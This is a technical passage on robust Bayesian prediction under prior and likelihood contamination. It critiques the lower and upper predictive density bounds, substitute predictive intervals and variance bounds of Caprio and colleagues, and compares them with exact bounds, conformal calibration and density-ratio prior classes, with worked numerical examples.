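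**The bound.** The terms (1 − ε)ηs and c are never negative. Dropping them from the denominator can only raise the ratio, and the rest cancels to leave 1 − η. The theorem therefore states that, for every ỹ,

lower predictive density ≤ (1 − η) f₀(ỹ).

At ỹ = 0 the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.270 = 0.257.

One factor of 1 − η in κ comes from the training data and the other from the new observation. The training-data factor cancels in the last step, so the factor that remains in the theorem reflects only the chance that the new observation is corrupted. If the analyst knew that the new observation would be clean, this factor would be absent, and the theorem would reduce to the statement that the lower density is at most the classical one.

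### A ceiling on the lower density

The theorem gives an upper bound on the lower density, but a cautious forecaster wants a lower bound, and the worst-case guarantees that Caprio and colleagues say their results provide would require one. The upper bound is 0.257, and the lower density under their own rule is a third less. The bound also does not depend on ε. If the analyst trusts the prior so little that ε = 0.5, the lower density under the rule falls to 0.072, while the bound is still 0.257.

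A shorter argument gives the same upper bound without a Choquet integral or a pessimistic rule. Suppose the contaminating prior puts its mass so far from the data that it has no posterior weight, and the contaminating densities are zero at both y and ỹ. The posterior is then the classical one, and the predictive density is (1 − η)f₀(ỹ). This combination belongs to the analyst's original sets, at least as a limit, so the exact lower density cannot be higher.

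The useful lower bound is κf₀(ỹ), which the proof reaches just before its last step. The exact lower density lies between this bound and the upper bound. The table gives all three at ỹ = 0 for different limits s on the contaminating density at x = 1. In the exact column, that density can take any value from 0 to s, again the same for every θ.

| Largest spike density s | Pessimistic rule, κf₀ | Exact lower density | Ceiling |
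|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.231 | 0.257 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.225 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.199 | 0.257 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.197 | 0.257 |

As the spike grows, the pessimistic value goes to 0 while the exact value barely changes. The pessimistic rule includes the spike in the denominator but not in the numerator. But if x was a recording error, the analyst should predict from the prior, which gives ỹ = 0 a density of 0.230 under the baseline. A tall spike therefore makes the rule's lower bound nearly useless in this example, even though the prediction is fairly robust. If the contaminating density may differ for each θ, the exact value at s = 1 drops a little further, to 0.214.

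These exact figures treat the contaminations of x and ỹ as unrelated. This does not affect them here, because one contaminating density can be high at 1 and zero at 0. It matters when ỹ is close to x, because a spike that covers both values also raises the density of ỹ. The new observation then behaves like a second draw from the same unknown sampling distribution, so the predictive density is no longer a ratio of two linear functions of that distribution. Basu met the same difficulty with repeated observations.

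### When the pessimistic rule is exact

The running example has one parameter, so the lump that explains x also largely determines the prediction for ỹ. This need not hold in a regression with many coefficients. Suppose that only the prior is contaminated, that there are more coefficients than training observations, and that the new input's features are not a linear combination of the training inputs' features, as is usually the case with random features. Then, for any value of the new output, some coefficient vector fits the training outputs perfectly and predicts that value.

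A contaminating prior can put its mass on a vector that fits the training data perfectly and predicts something very far from ỹ. This lump has the highest possible likelihood and gives ỹ a density close to 0, so the exact lower density is

(1 − ε)m f₀(ỹ) / [(1 − ε)m + ε sup L].

That is the pessimistic value. The Choquet integral lies between the two bounds, so it equals them too. The rule looked wasteful in the one-parameter example, but it therefore loses nothing under prior contamination in a regression with more coefficients than data, a case that Caprio and colleagues study. The treatment of the spike can still make the rule too cautious when the likelihood is also contaminated.

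With fewer coefficients than observations, the exact bound can be higher than the pessimistic one and is still easy to compute. The density of ỹ depends on the coefficients only through the mean they predict for the new input. For each predicted mean, the worst lump is at the coefficients that fit the training data best among those that predict that mean. Computing the bound therefore only requires a search over the predicted mean, which is a single number however many coefficients there are.

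### The upper predictive density

For the upper predictive density, Caprio and colleagues prove a companion result:

upper predictive density ≥ (1 − η) f₀(ỹ) + η u(ỹ),

where u is any probability density for the new observation. The proof uses the optimistic rule, whose denominator is here (1 − ε)(1 − η)m. Leaving the contaminations out of the numerator gives the classical posterior density, so the upper posterior density is at least that large at every θ. Averaging the contaminated density (1 − η)f(ỹ | θ) + ηu(ỹ) over the classical posterior gives the stated bound.

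This bound is again in the less useful direction, because a lower bound on the upper density does not limit how large that density can be. In the running example with u(0) = 1, the lower bound at ỹ = 0 is 0.257 + 0.05 = 0.307. The exact upper density is 0.323 if no contaminating density for x or ỹ exceeds 1 and the contamination of x is the same for every θ. The worst prior now has its lump near θ = 0.2, a value that fits x = 1 reasonably well and makes ỹ = 0 likely.

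The proof assumes that the contaminating densities for the data are bounded and that the contaminated priors have a common upper density. If M bounds the contaminating prior densities, (1 − ε)π₀(θ) + εM is such an upper density. But if it is used in the optimistic rule when both the data and the new observation can be corrupted, the product of the three upper densities contains the term εM · ηs · ηu(ỹ), which is constant in θ. The integral of this term over an unbounded parameter space is infinite, so the rule's upper predictive density is also infinite and the inequality holds trivially.

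The right-hand side is a lower bound on the exact upper density because it is one of the predictive densities that the sets allow. The classical posterior belongs to the updated set, at least as a limit, and the analyst may contaminate the new observation with u. This argument does not require the prior densities to be bounded. It therefore supports the paper's remark that the predictive bounds do not need that assumption, although the paper's proof of the upper bound uses it.

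The upper density is finite only if the analyst limits the height of u, rather than allowing "any probability density". For example, a uniform density of width 0.01 around ỹ = 0 has height 100 and raises the lower bound on the upper density to 5.26, and narrower densities raise it without limit. Choosing u = f₀ shows only that the upper density is never below the classical one.

Together, the two inequalities resemble the bounds of a contamination set placed directly around the classical predictive distribution, with lower density (1 − η)f₀ and upper density (1 − η)f₀ + ηu. Caprio and colleagues conclude that contaminating the prior and likelihood has approximately this effect if the contaminations are not too extreme. But the inequalities show only that the true range is at least as wide. In the running example with s = 1, contaminating the predictive distribution directly lowers the classical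 density at ỹ = 0 by 5%, while the exact lower density is 17% below the classical density and the pessimistic value is 38% below it. An analyst who replaced the full calculation with a 5% contamination of the predictive distribution would therefore considerably understate the effect of doubting the prior and the data.

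## Predictive regions and variances from the bounds

Forecasters usually report an interval for a new observation rather than a full density. An ordinary Bayesian can use the highest density region, the smallest set of values with a chosen probability. In the running example with x = 1, the classical predictive distribution is N(2/3, 5/3), and its 90% region is (−1.46, 2.79).

Coolen (1992), in *Imprecise highest density regions related to intervals of measures*, extended this idea to sets of distributions. An imprecise highest density region at level 1 − α is the smallest region whose lower probability equals 1 − α. Every distribution in the set therefore gives it a probability of at least 1 − α. Coolen studied sets of densities that lie, before normalisation, between given lower and upper functions. For these sets, the region is the ordinary highest density region of one particular density.

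### A classical interval as a substitute

In 2026, Caprio and colleagues applied this definition to the contaminated regression model. As a computable substitute for the region, they proposed the classical predictive interval at level

β = (1 − α)/(1 − η).

For α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, β is 94.7%, and the interval in the running example is (−1.83, 3.17).

The lower predictive density never exceeds (1 − η)f₀(ỹ), the upper bound from the previous section. Let S be the imprecise region. Integrating this inequality over S shows that 1 − α is at most (1 − η) times the classical probability of S, so S has a classical probability of at least β. The classical interval at level β is the shortest region with that probability, so it cannot be longer than S.

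A cautious forecaster needs a region that is never too short. The substitute may be too short, though never too long, and the argument does not guarantee it a lower probability of 1 − α. The same inequality also implies that every bounded region has a lower probability below 1 − η, because the new observation may itself be corrupted and fall outside the region. With η = 0.05, no bounded interval can reach a lower probability of 95%, even if the prior and the training data are uncontaminated.

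### How far the substitute falls short

Under the pessimistic rule, the lower probability of a bounded region is its classical probability times the retention factor κ. The correct 90% region is therefore the classical interval at level 0.9/κ, provided κ is above 0.9. In the running example, κ is that high only when there is very little contamination. With ε = η = 0.01 and a spike density of 1, κ is 0.923, so the region is the 97.5% classical interval, which has length 5.81. The substitute has length 4.37 and a lower probability of only 0.84.

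κ is 0.622 at the usual values of ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05. No bounded region has a lower probability above 0.622, so the 90% region does not exist. The formula for the substitute still returns an interval, with no sign of the problem.

The pessimistic rule causes this failure, not the contamination. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the worst case for a wide interval combines a spike of density 1 at x with a lump of prior mass very far away. The posterior then gives 77% probability to the classical explanation of x, 21% to a recording error and 2% to the distant lump. A region must also allow for the 5% chance that the new observation is corrupted. The smallest region with lower probability 0.9 is (−2.66, 3.60). As in Coolen's theorem, it is the highest density region of a single density, which here mixes the classical predictive density and the prior predictive density in the ratio 79 to 21.

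| Interval | Length | Classical probability | Lower probability, pessimistic rule | Lower probability, generalised Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical 90%, (−1.46, 2.79) | 4.25 | 0.900 | 0.560 | 0.804 |
| Substitute, (−1.83, 3.17) | 5.00 | 0.947 | 0.589 | 0.854 |
| Exact robust 90%, (−2.66, 3.60) | 6.26 | 0.984 | 0.612 | 0.900 |

The substitute closes about half of the gap between the classical interval's lower probability and the target. The exact region is 25% longer.

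Another difficulty is that Caprio and colleagues define the lower probability of a region as the integral of the lower density over it. This is harmless under the pessimistic rule, which multiplies the whole density by one constant. Under the generalised Bayes rule, however, no single prior produces the whole lower density, so the integral combines worst cases that cannot occur together. In the running example, the exact lower density is below 85% of the classical density everywhere, so its integral is below 0.85 even over the whole line, and this definition would again give no 90% region. A forecaster should instead minimise the probability of the whole region over the credal set.

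That calculation is easy when the set consists of the mixtures of a few distributions. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives an example with Poisson counts and several gamma priors, each from a different experiment. Each prior leads to a negative binomial predictive distribution, and a region is valid for the whole set if it is valid for each of these. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) uses a cruder method, taking the union of the individual highest density regions. The union is always valid but may be longer than necessary. For a contamination set it is useless, since the contaminating mass can be placed on any value of ỹ, which adds that value to the union.

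### Choosing η on held-out data

Because the substitute has no guarantee of its own, Caprio and colleagues suggest calibrating it on labelled observations held out from fitting. The analyst tries a grid of values for η and keeps the smallest whose intervals contain at least a fraction 1 − α of these observations. When neither such data nor outside knowledge of the corruption is available, they recommend reporting results for a range of η values.

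The interval depends on η only through its level β, so this procedure in effect chooses the width of a classical interval. The selected η need not be close to the fraction of corrupted data. For example, if the training sample is large, the assumed noise variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, then 90% coverage requires a classical interval at level 99.9%, and the procedure selects η = 0.099 even though no observation is corrupted. It never selects a value above α = 0.1, however many observations are corrupted, because the interval at η = α is already the whole line.

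Split conformal prediction also chooses a width from held-out errors, but corrects for sample size. If we divide each of the m held-out errors by its predictive standard deviation and rank the results by absolute value, the grid search in effect takes the error of rank m(1 − α), rounded up, when the uncalibrated interval is too short. The conformal rule in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) uses rank (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For m = 20 and α = 0.1, these are the 18th and 19th smallest errors. A new error is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 gaps around the old ones, so the expected coverage is 18/21 = 86% for the grid search and 19/21 = 90% for the conformal rule. With 100 observations, the grid search falls short of 90% by less than one percentage point.

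Both figures are averages over inputs, so coverage may be much lower for some kinds of input. Both also require the held-out and new observations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the conformal guarantee needs no credal set. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier contrast it with the guarantee of an imprecise region, which holds only for distributions in the analyst's set. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a conformal region is the imprecise highest density region of a credal set built from the data.

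Errors in the held-out data can break exchangeability with clean new observations. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) points out that the guarantee then applies to new observations with the same share of errors, not to clean ones. Clean observations lose little coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that a contaminated share ε raises the allowed miss rate from α to at most α/(1 − ε), so with 5% contamination, a 10% miss rate becomes at most about 10.5%.

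The opposite case, where the held-out data are clean but 5% of future observations are corrupted, is worse. An interval with 90% coverage on clean data may then cover only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of future observations. The analyst can prevent this by calibrating the interval to 94.7% coverage on the clean data, since 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90. The formula (1 − α)/(1 − η) is therefore correct as a target for measured coverage, but not as the level of the classical interval, because an interval with a classical probability of 94.7% may contain far fewer of the actual observations.

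We cannot use held-out data to calibrate an interval for θ in the same way, because nobody observes θ. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, instead adjust credible regions until they have the required coverage at every fixed parameter value. In the running example, the classical 95% interval covers θ in 98% of repetitions if θ = 0 but in only 66% if θ = 4. Coverage at every θ protects against any error in the prior, but not against an error in the likelihood.

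### Bounds on the predictive variance

Caprio and colleagues also use the predictive densities to bound the variance of the new observation. They define the lower predictive variance as the smallest value, over all constants c, of

∫ (ỹ − c)² f̲(ỹ) dỹ,

where f̲ is the lower predictive density. Since f̲ is at most (1 − η)f₀, setting c to the classical mean shows that the lower variance is at most (1 − η)V, where V is the classical predictive variance. In the running example, V is 1.67 and the bound is 1.58.

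This integral can be smaller than the variance of every predictive distribution that the analyst's sets allow, because the lower density has total mass κ instead of 1. Under the pessimistic rule, the integral equals κV = 1.04, but those variances are all at least 1.47. More contamination reduces the integral further, even though the forecaster knows less, so a low value does not mean that the new observation might be easy to predict. Replacing the integral with the lower expectation of (ỹ − c)² avoids the problem, because the smallest value over c is the smallest variance of any distribution in the set.

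The upper variance is infinite without further restrictions, since a corrupted observation may lie arbitrarily far away and its squared distance grows without limit. Caprio and colleagues therefore truncate the classical predictive distribution to an interval [a, b] and spread the contamination uniformly over it. If V′ is the variance of the truncated distribution and p is the classical probability of [a, b], the upper variance is at least

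(1 − η)pV′ + η(b − a)²/12.

The last term contains the variance of the uniform distribution on [a, b], (b − a)²/12, which equals k²V/3 if a and b lie k predictive standard deviations on either side of the mean. For a wide interval, p is close to 1. The table shows the effect of k for η = 0.05. Its last column gives the largest possible variance when the analyst contaminates the untruncated classical predictive distribution directly and confines the contamination to [a, b].

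| k | Classical probability of [a, b] | Bound on upper variance, as a multiple of V | Largest variance, as a multiple of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.62 | 5.95 |

At k = 2 the bound is below the classical variance, so it is uninformative. At larger k, it mainly reflects the analyst's choice of interval. The bound is well below the largest variance in every row, because the worst contamination puts half its mass at each end of the interval and so contributes three times as much variance as a uniform one. Caprio and colleagues suggest k = 3 as a conventional choice and leave a better rule for future work.

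### Decisions with a contaminated prediction

The same infinity arises in decisions based on predictions. A shop that orders stock pays for unsold items and for unmet demand, and both costs can grow without limit. If ε is positive and demand can take any value, the worst-case expected cost is infinite for every order, so it cannot be used to choose between orders.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, restrict the contamination to a bounded "bulk" set learned from the data. The worst-case expected loss within the bulk is the upper expectation from the section on Choquet integrals: (1 − ε) times the expected loss under a reference distribution, plus ε times the largest loss in the bulk. The reference can be a Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, restricted to the bulk. A separate term accounts for losses outside the bulk, assuming the loss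 has a finite moment.

Chen and colleagues use part of the data to choose the shape of the bulk and the other m observations to choose its size. They enlarge the set until the fraction of those m observations inside it exceeds the target probability by a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). The set then contains at least the target probability with confidence 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and m = 1,000, the margin is 0.043, so this method cannot certify that a set contains more than 95.7% of the probability. They note that a three-sigma rule does not provide this guarantee in general. A normal distribution has 0.3% of its probability at least three standard deviations from the mean, but some distributions have as much as 11%.

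Chen and colleagues tested the method on stock orders for five products with heavy-tailed demand, adding demand spikes to 10% or 20% of the test cases. It gave a better trade-off between average cost and variability than its competitors, though large values of ε were too cautious when there were no spikes. They also fitted house prices in eastern California and predicted those in the west. The average absolute error was 13% below that of the best competing method in the main comparison. These results support contamination sets as a practical tool for decisions, but the analyst still has to choose ε. They point out that the analyst cannot tell from training data alone how contaminated future data will be, and they tune ε on validation data for the housing test.

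### Double descent and the simulations

The variance bounds are also useful in random-feature regression, which fits one coefficient to each of N random features. As N grows, the error on new data falls, then rises to a peak near N = n, where n is the number of training observations. There the model has just enough coefficients to fit the training data exactly, and small errors in the labels can produce huge coefficients. With more features, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest coefficients is more stable, so the error falls again. This pattern is called double descent. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) derives the error curve precisely for large models.

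Caprio and colleagues ask whether contamination moves the peak in test error. They simulated data from a random-feature model with normal noise, fixed the ratio of observations to inputs and varied the number of features. They first split the test error into squared bias and variance over repeated draws of the training data and the features. The bias changed smoothly with the number of features, and the variance produced the whole peak.

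They then drew bands around the variance curve for η = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The lower edge is (1 − η)V and the upper edge comes from the truncated bound. With k = 3, for example, the bands would run from 0.95V to 1.07V, from 0.90V to 1.17V and from 0.80V to 1.38V. Both edges are constant multiples of V, so they peak where V peaks, and the bands illustrate the formula without providing independent evidence for it.

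Their formal result covers only these edges. The lower variance lies somewhere below the lower edge and the upper variance somewhere above the upper edge, and either could peak at a different N than its edge does. For example, under the pessimistic rule the lower variance is κV, and κ changes with the number of features.

The result also assumes that the classical predictive variance has a double-descent peak. Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023), in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, cast doubt on this. They estimate the noise variance from the training error and let the model grow in proportion to the data. As the ridge penalty then tends to 0, the test error at N = n diverges but the average predictive variance stays finite. However, their finite-size simulations show numerical instability near N = n when the penalty is small. The test error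 and the predictive variance can behave differently because the variance in the simulated error curve describes how much the fitted prediction changes between training sets, while V describes the width of one predictive distribution.

In their last experiment, Caprio and colleagues corrupted each training label with probability η by adding a fixed amount much larger than the noise. They then fitted the model without a ridge penalty. As η increased, the peak in the test error grew substantially but stayed near N = n.

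The peak stays in place because, without a penalty, the fitted coefficients are a linear function of the labels, and the matrix that becomes nearly singular at N = n depends only on the inputs and the random features. Corrupting the labels changes only how much error this matrix amplifies. For example, adding ten noise standard deviations to 5% of the labels raises the variance of the label errors almost sixfold. But the upper edge of the 5% band is only 7% above V at k = 3, so the bands give little indication of how high the peak will rise.

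## When the robust answer is close to the classical posterior

Caprio and colleagues treat directly contaminating the classical predictive distribution as roughly equivalent to contaminating the prior and the likelihood. Under a condition in their proof, this is a good approximation only when ε and η are small and both contaminations are also small compared with the marginal likelihood m(y).

### The condition behind the approximation

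Under the pessimistic rule, the lower predictive density is the classical density multiplied by the retention factor κ. Dividing the numerator and denominator of κ by (1 − ε)(1 − η)m(y) gives

κ = (1 − η) / [1 + εR/(1 − ε) + ηs/((1 − ε)(1 − η)m(y))], where R = sup L / m(y)

and s is the height of the contaminating density at the observed data. The approximation therefore requires ε sup L and ηs both to be small compared with m(y).

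R, the worst-case ratio from the discussion of prior-data conflict, is 2.05 at x = 1 and 24.9 at x = 4 in the running example. It is the highest likelihood divided by the average likelihood, so it is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the data are uninformative about θ. If only the prior is contaminated, κ is at least 0.9 for ε up to 0.05 at x = 1, but only up to 0.004 at x = 4. The other ratio, s/m(y), is 5.1 at x = 1 and 62 at x = 4 for a spike of height 1.

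If the condition holds, the lower bounds are close to the classical answer, apart from the factor 1 − η. The answer may still be robust when the condition fails, because the pessimistic bound can be far below the exact one.

### More data and a larger ratio

One might expect the prior to matter less as data accumulate, and R to fall. It rises instead. For n observations with mean x̄, the running example has

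R = √(2n + 1) exp(x̄² / (4 + 2/n)).

The likelihood is concentrated within a few multiples of 1/√n of x̄, and the share of the prior's mass in that region shrinks at the same rate. The likelihood averaged over the prior therefore shrinks like 1/√n relative to the likelihood at the best parameter value.

The same happens in any regular model with k parameters. Laplace's approximation replaces the likelihood near its peak θ̂ with a normal curve and gives

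R ≈ (n/2π)^(k/2) |I|^(1/2) / π₀(θ̂),

where |I| is the determinant of the Fisher information for one observation, which measures how sharply that observation distinguishes nearby parameter values. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, use this limit to study a measure of sensitivity that turns out to equal R. It is the largest possible change in the posterior per unit of change in the prior, for very small changes, with both measured by total variation distance. It grows like n^(k/2), which would mean that the posterior becomes more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate. They call this conclusion counterintuitive and reject the measure as a diagnostic.

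Whether the growth matters for a contamination set with a fixed ε depends on the question being asked. The table uses a sample mean of 1, ε = 0.1 and an exact likelihood. Its last two columns give the lower predictive density at ỹ = 0 as a fraction of the classical density.

| n | R | Lower posterior, classical 95% interval | Lower posterior, θ > 0 | Prediction, exact | Prediction, pessimistic rule |
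|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.815 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 0.71 | above 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 182 | 0.24 | above 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.05 |

The lower posterior of an event depends on the highest likelihood outside it. For the event θ > 0, that maximum is at θ = 0, a fixed distance from the sample mean. The likelihood there is e^(−n/2) times the peak, which falls much faster than R rises. The classical interval, however, shrinks as n grows, so its ends stay about 1.96 standard errors from the sample mean. The likelihood just outside it approaches 15% of the peak, so the contamination's advantage over the baseline grows with R. With 10,000 observations, prior mass concentrated just outside the interval predicts the data about 27 times as well as the baseline prior does.

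The bounds for predictions behave like those for the fixed event. The lump keeps its weight only if it lies within a few standard errors of the sample mean, and with 10,000 observations a standard error is 0.01. Moving θ by a few hundredths hardly changes the density of a new observation. The pessimistic rule does not account for this, so its bound becomes nearly useless as the exact bound approaches the classical density.

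### How much wider a robust interval has to be

A slightly wider interval raises the lower posterior from 0.24 to 0.95, so θ is still well known after 10,000 observations. If the interval is centred on the sample mean, it has to extend 2.0 standard errors on each side for n = 1, 2.75 for n = 100 and 3.45 for n = 10,000. As n grows, the likelihood at the ends of the interval, relative to its peak, has to fall as fast as 1/√n, which requires a half-width of roughly √(log n) standard errors. The interval still shrinks to a point, but more slowly than the classical one.

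The range of posterior means follows the same pattern. It runs from 0.58 to 0.83 for n = 1, from 0.94 to 1.06 for n = 100, and from 0.985 to 1.015 for n = 10,000. The width falls from 0.25 to 0.03, but it rises from 0.3 to 2.9 when measured in posterior standard deviations.

Sivaganesan reports that for most classes of priors in the literature, the ranges of posterior quantities shrink to zero as data accumulate, citing Pericchi and Walley's 1991 paper on robust credible intervals among others. This is consistent with the falling bound for the classical interval, because that interval is a different event at each sample size.

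Limiting the height of the contaminating densities removes the growth relative to the posterior standard deviation. Sivaganesan proves that the posterior mean then stays within order 1/√n of the maximum-likelihood estimate, and within order 1/n if the slopes of the densities are limited too. In the running example, again with a sample mean of 1, the lower posterior of the classical 95% interval stays near 0.93 in large samples if the height limit is 1, and near 0.76 if the limit is 10. It stays near 0.94 if every contamination must have a single peak at 0.

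Gustafson and Wasserman show that their sensitivity measure, by contrast, can diverge at the same rate even when all the contaminating densities share an upper bound, so excluding point masses does not guarantee convergence. In their normal example, the measure does converge to zero if the alternative priors are normal with the same variance as the baseline prior. It is then close to the standard error divided by the prior standard deviation, multiplied by a factor that grows with the conflict between the prior and the data. In the running example, with a sample mean of 1 and 100 observations, the measure is about 0.1, compared with 18.2 for unrestricted priors.

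### When the model grows with the data

The exponent k/2 makes dimension a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose the model has five parameters, each with its own N(0, 2) prior and its own 100 observations with mean 1. R is then 18.2⁵, or about 2 million, and keeping κ above 0.9 requires an ε below 6 in 100 million. Gustafson, in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, similarly concludes that his own measures behave sensibly in large samples only if the set of alternative priors becomes less rich as the dimension increases.

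In random-feature regression, the number of coefficients N grows in proportion to the number of observations n. The marginal likelihood of the outputs is a normal density, so R has an explicit form. Let r be the smaller of N and n. The baseline prior and the features define r independent directions in the space of outputs. Let λᵢ be the variance the prior gives to the signal in direction i, divided by the noise variance. If the data behave as the baseline model predicts, then on average

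log R = r/2 + ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ).

When the number of coefficients is fixed, each λᵢ grows in proportion to n, which gives the earlier growth rate of n^(k/2). In the proportional setting, r grows with n, so the first term alone makes R grow exponentially, however well the prior matches the truth.

For example, with 20 observations, more than 20 coefficients and λᵢ = 1 in every direction, R is typically about 20 million. If ε = 0.1, κ is then about 4 in 10 million, and κ exceeds 0.9 only if ε is below about 5 in a billion. With 100 observations, R is about 10³⁷.

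As shown earlier, the pessimistic rule's bound is usually exact under prior contamination when there are more coefficients than observations, so the rule is not the cause here. If a prior puts 10% of its mass on a coefficient vector that fits the training data perfectly, that vector gets almost all the posterior weight, even if its prediction for the new input is absurd.

When the number of coefficients is a fixed fraction, less than one, of the number of observations, a lump of prior mass can lie up to about √(2 log R) standard errors from the best-fitting prediction before it loses its advantage. This limit grows like √N while the standard error of the prediction does not shrink, so the exact lower predictive density at any fixed value also falls exponentially. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, the standard error shrinks like 1/√n and log R grows only like log n, so the prediction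 remains robust.

Caprio and colleagues study double descent in the proportional setting. Their upper bound on the lower predictive density remains true there, but for a fixed ε the lower density tends to zero, so the claimed approximation fails as the model grows.

### Spikes in many dimensions

The spike term has the same problem. A uniform spike on a box with sides of length w has height w^(−n). The density of n normal observations with standard deviation 1 shrinks by an average factor of √(2πe) ≈ 4.13 per observation. The ratio s/m(y) therefore grows exponentially with n if the sides are shorter than about 4.13 noise standard deviations, and shrinks exponentially if they are longer. If the regression model grows with the data, the threshold is somewhat higher because the marginal likelihood is smaller.

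In the running example, ten observations with mean 1 and squared deviations that add up to 9 have a marginal likelihood of 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. If the box has sides of length 1, s/m(y) is about 5 million, compared with 5.1 for a single observation of 1. If the sides have length 5, the ratio for the ten observations is 0.52. A box "concentrated near the data" is narrow by design, so for any fixed η, the spike eventually gives the sample a far higher density than the baseline model does as the number of observations grows.

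The consequences depend on the update rule. Under the pessimistic rule, κ falls to about 3 in a million for η = 0.05 and sides of length 1. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the worst case is that the whole sample was an error, so the lower posterior probability of θ > 0 falls back to its prior value of 0.45, even though ten observations with a mean of 1 are strong evidence that θ is positive.

Fixed values of ε and η therefore do not represent the same amount of doubt as a model grows. Reducing ε in proportion to 1/R would keep κ stable, but nobody can judge whether ε should be one in a billion or one in a trillion for a given prior. It is more sensible to restrict which contaminating distributions are allowed. For the likelihood, the analyst could contaminate each observation separately, using densities as wide as the errors they expect.

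For the prior, Sivaganesan suggests contaminating only one-dimensional distributions, partly because people find these easier to specify. Al-Labadi and Evans give the formula this requires. They contaminate the prior of a single quantity ψ and keep the baseline distribution of the other parameters given ψ. The bounds then depend on

R_ψ = sup over ψ of π₀(ψ | y) / π₀(ψ),

which is the largest factor by which the data raise the density of ψ.

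In the five-parameter example, contaminating only the prior of one parameter reduces the ratio from 2 million to 18.2. In a regression, ψ can be the mean output at the new input. If the data halve the prior variance of ψ, R_ψ is typically about 2.3, however many coefficients the model has. This approach requires the analyst to trust the baseline prior for everything else about the coefficients.

### Density-ratio sets

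Another option is a set of priors whose imprecision does not grow with R. DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, represent partial prior knowledge by a lower and an upper measure. In terms of densities, the set contains every prior that lies between two functions l(θ) and u(θ) before normalisation. The simplest version takes l = π₀ and u = kπ₀ for some k > 1, which gives the dilation-immune neighbourhoods described earlier.

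Bayes' rule multiplies every prior by the likelihood. It therefore turns the bounds l and u into Ll and Lu, and leaves their ratio unchanged at every θ. The normalising constant does not matter because the set is defined before normalisation. To find the lower posterior of an event A, use the lower function inside A and the upper function outside it. If p is the classical posterior probability of A, the bounds for the simplest version are

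- lower: p / [p + k(1 − p)],
- upper: kp / [kp + 1 − p].

Equivalently, the lower posterior odds are the classical odds divided by k, and the upper odds are the classical odds multiplied by k. Neither R, the sample size nor the number of parameters appears in these formulas.

With k = 11/9, this set gives θ > 0 the same prior interval, [0.45, 0.55], as the contamination set with ε = 0.1. The classical 95% interval then has a posterior probability between 0.940 and 0.959, whether there is one observation or 10,000 and whether the model has one parameter or five. DeRoberts and Hartigan prove that the range of posterior expectations is asymptotically the posterior mean plus or minus a constant number of posterior standard deviations. In the running example that number is 0.08 at every sample size, and for k = 2 it is 0.28.

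According to *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025), Wasserman showed in 1992 that density-ratio classes are the only classes of densities closed under both Bayesian updating and marginalisation. Closure under marginalisation means that after some parameters are integrated out, the priors for the rest still form a density-ratio class. An analyst can therefore update one observation at a time, or discard nuisance parameters, without the extra imprecision that builds up when one keeps only the lower probabilities of a contamination set.

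They achieve this stability by leaving out many priors. For a baseline of N(0, 2), they exclude point masses, every other normal prior and the heavy-tailed Cauchy prior mentioned earlier. The range of posterior means therefore stays narrow even when the prior and the data conflict. At x = 6, with k = 11/9, the posterior mean lies between 3.93 and 4.07, but the Cauchy prior with the same quartiles gives about 5.6.

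Bounds that are not proportional to each other allow more variation. Pericchi reports that he and Walley proposed using an elicited prior for l and a flat or other default prior for u, with the two touching at the peak of l. In the running example, a flat u admits every N(0, v) with v above 2, but it requires every prior to have its highest density at 0 and still excludes the matching Cauchy. The lower posterior of the classical 95% interval does fall under conflict, from 0.84 at x = 1 to 0.12 at x = 4. For a large sample with mean 1, the lower posterior is about 0.94, because u/l is only e^(1/4) ≈ 1.28 near θ = 1.

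Gustafson and Wasserman prove that their measure diverges for any class that contains even a very small density-ratio neighbourhood of the baseline, but the posterior may still move very little. With 10,000 observations whose mean is 1, raising the prior density by 10% within one standard error of that mean moves the prior by 0.0004 in total variation distance and the posterior by 0.02, about 46 times as far. If the prior density at any point changes by at most 10% relative to the density at any other point, the posterior can never move by more than 0.024, however large the sample. A large derivative need not imply wide bounds, so the analyst should compute the bounds directly.

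### Reporting sensitivity

When nothing in the problem determines ε and η, Caprio and colleagues recommend reporting results over a grid of plausible values. The table does this for the lower posterior probability of the classical 95% interval after one observation in the running example. It uses the exact bounds and lets the data contamination have any density up to 1, the same for every θ.

| Observation | ε | η = 0 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.10 |
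|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 (R = 2.05) | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| x = 4 (R = 24.9) | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

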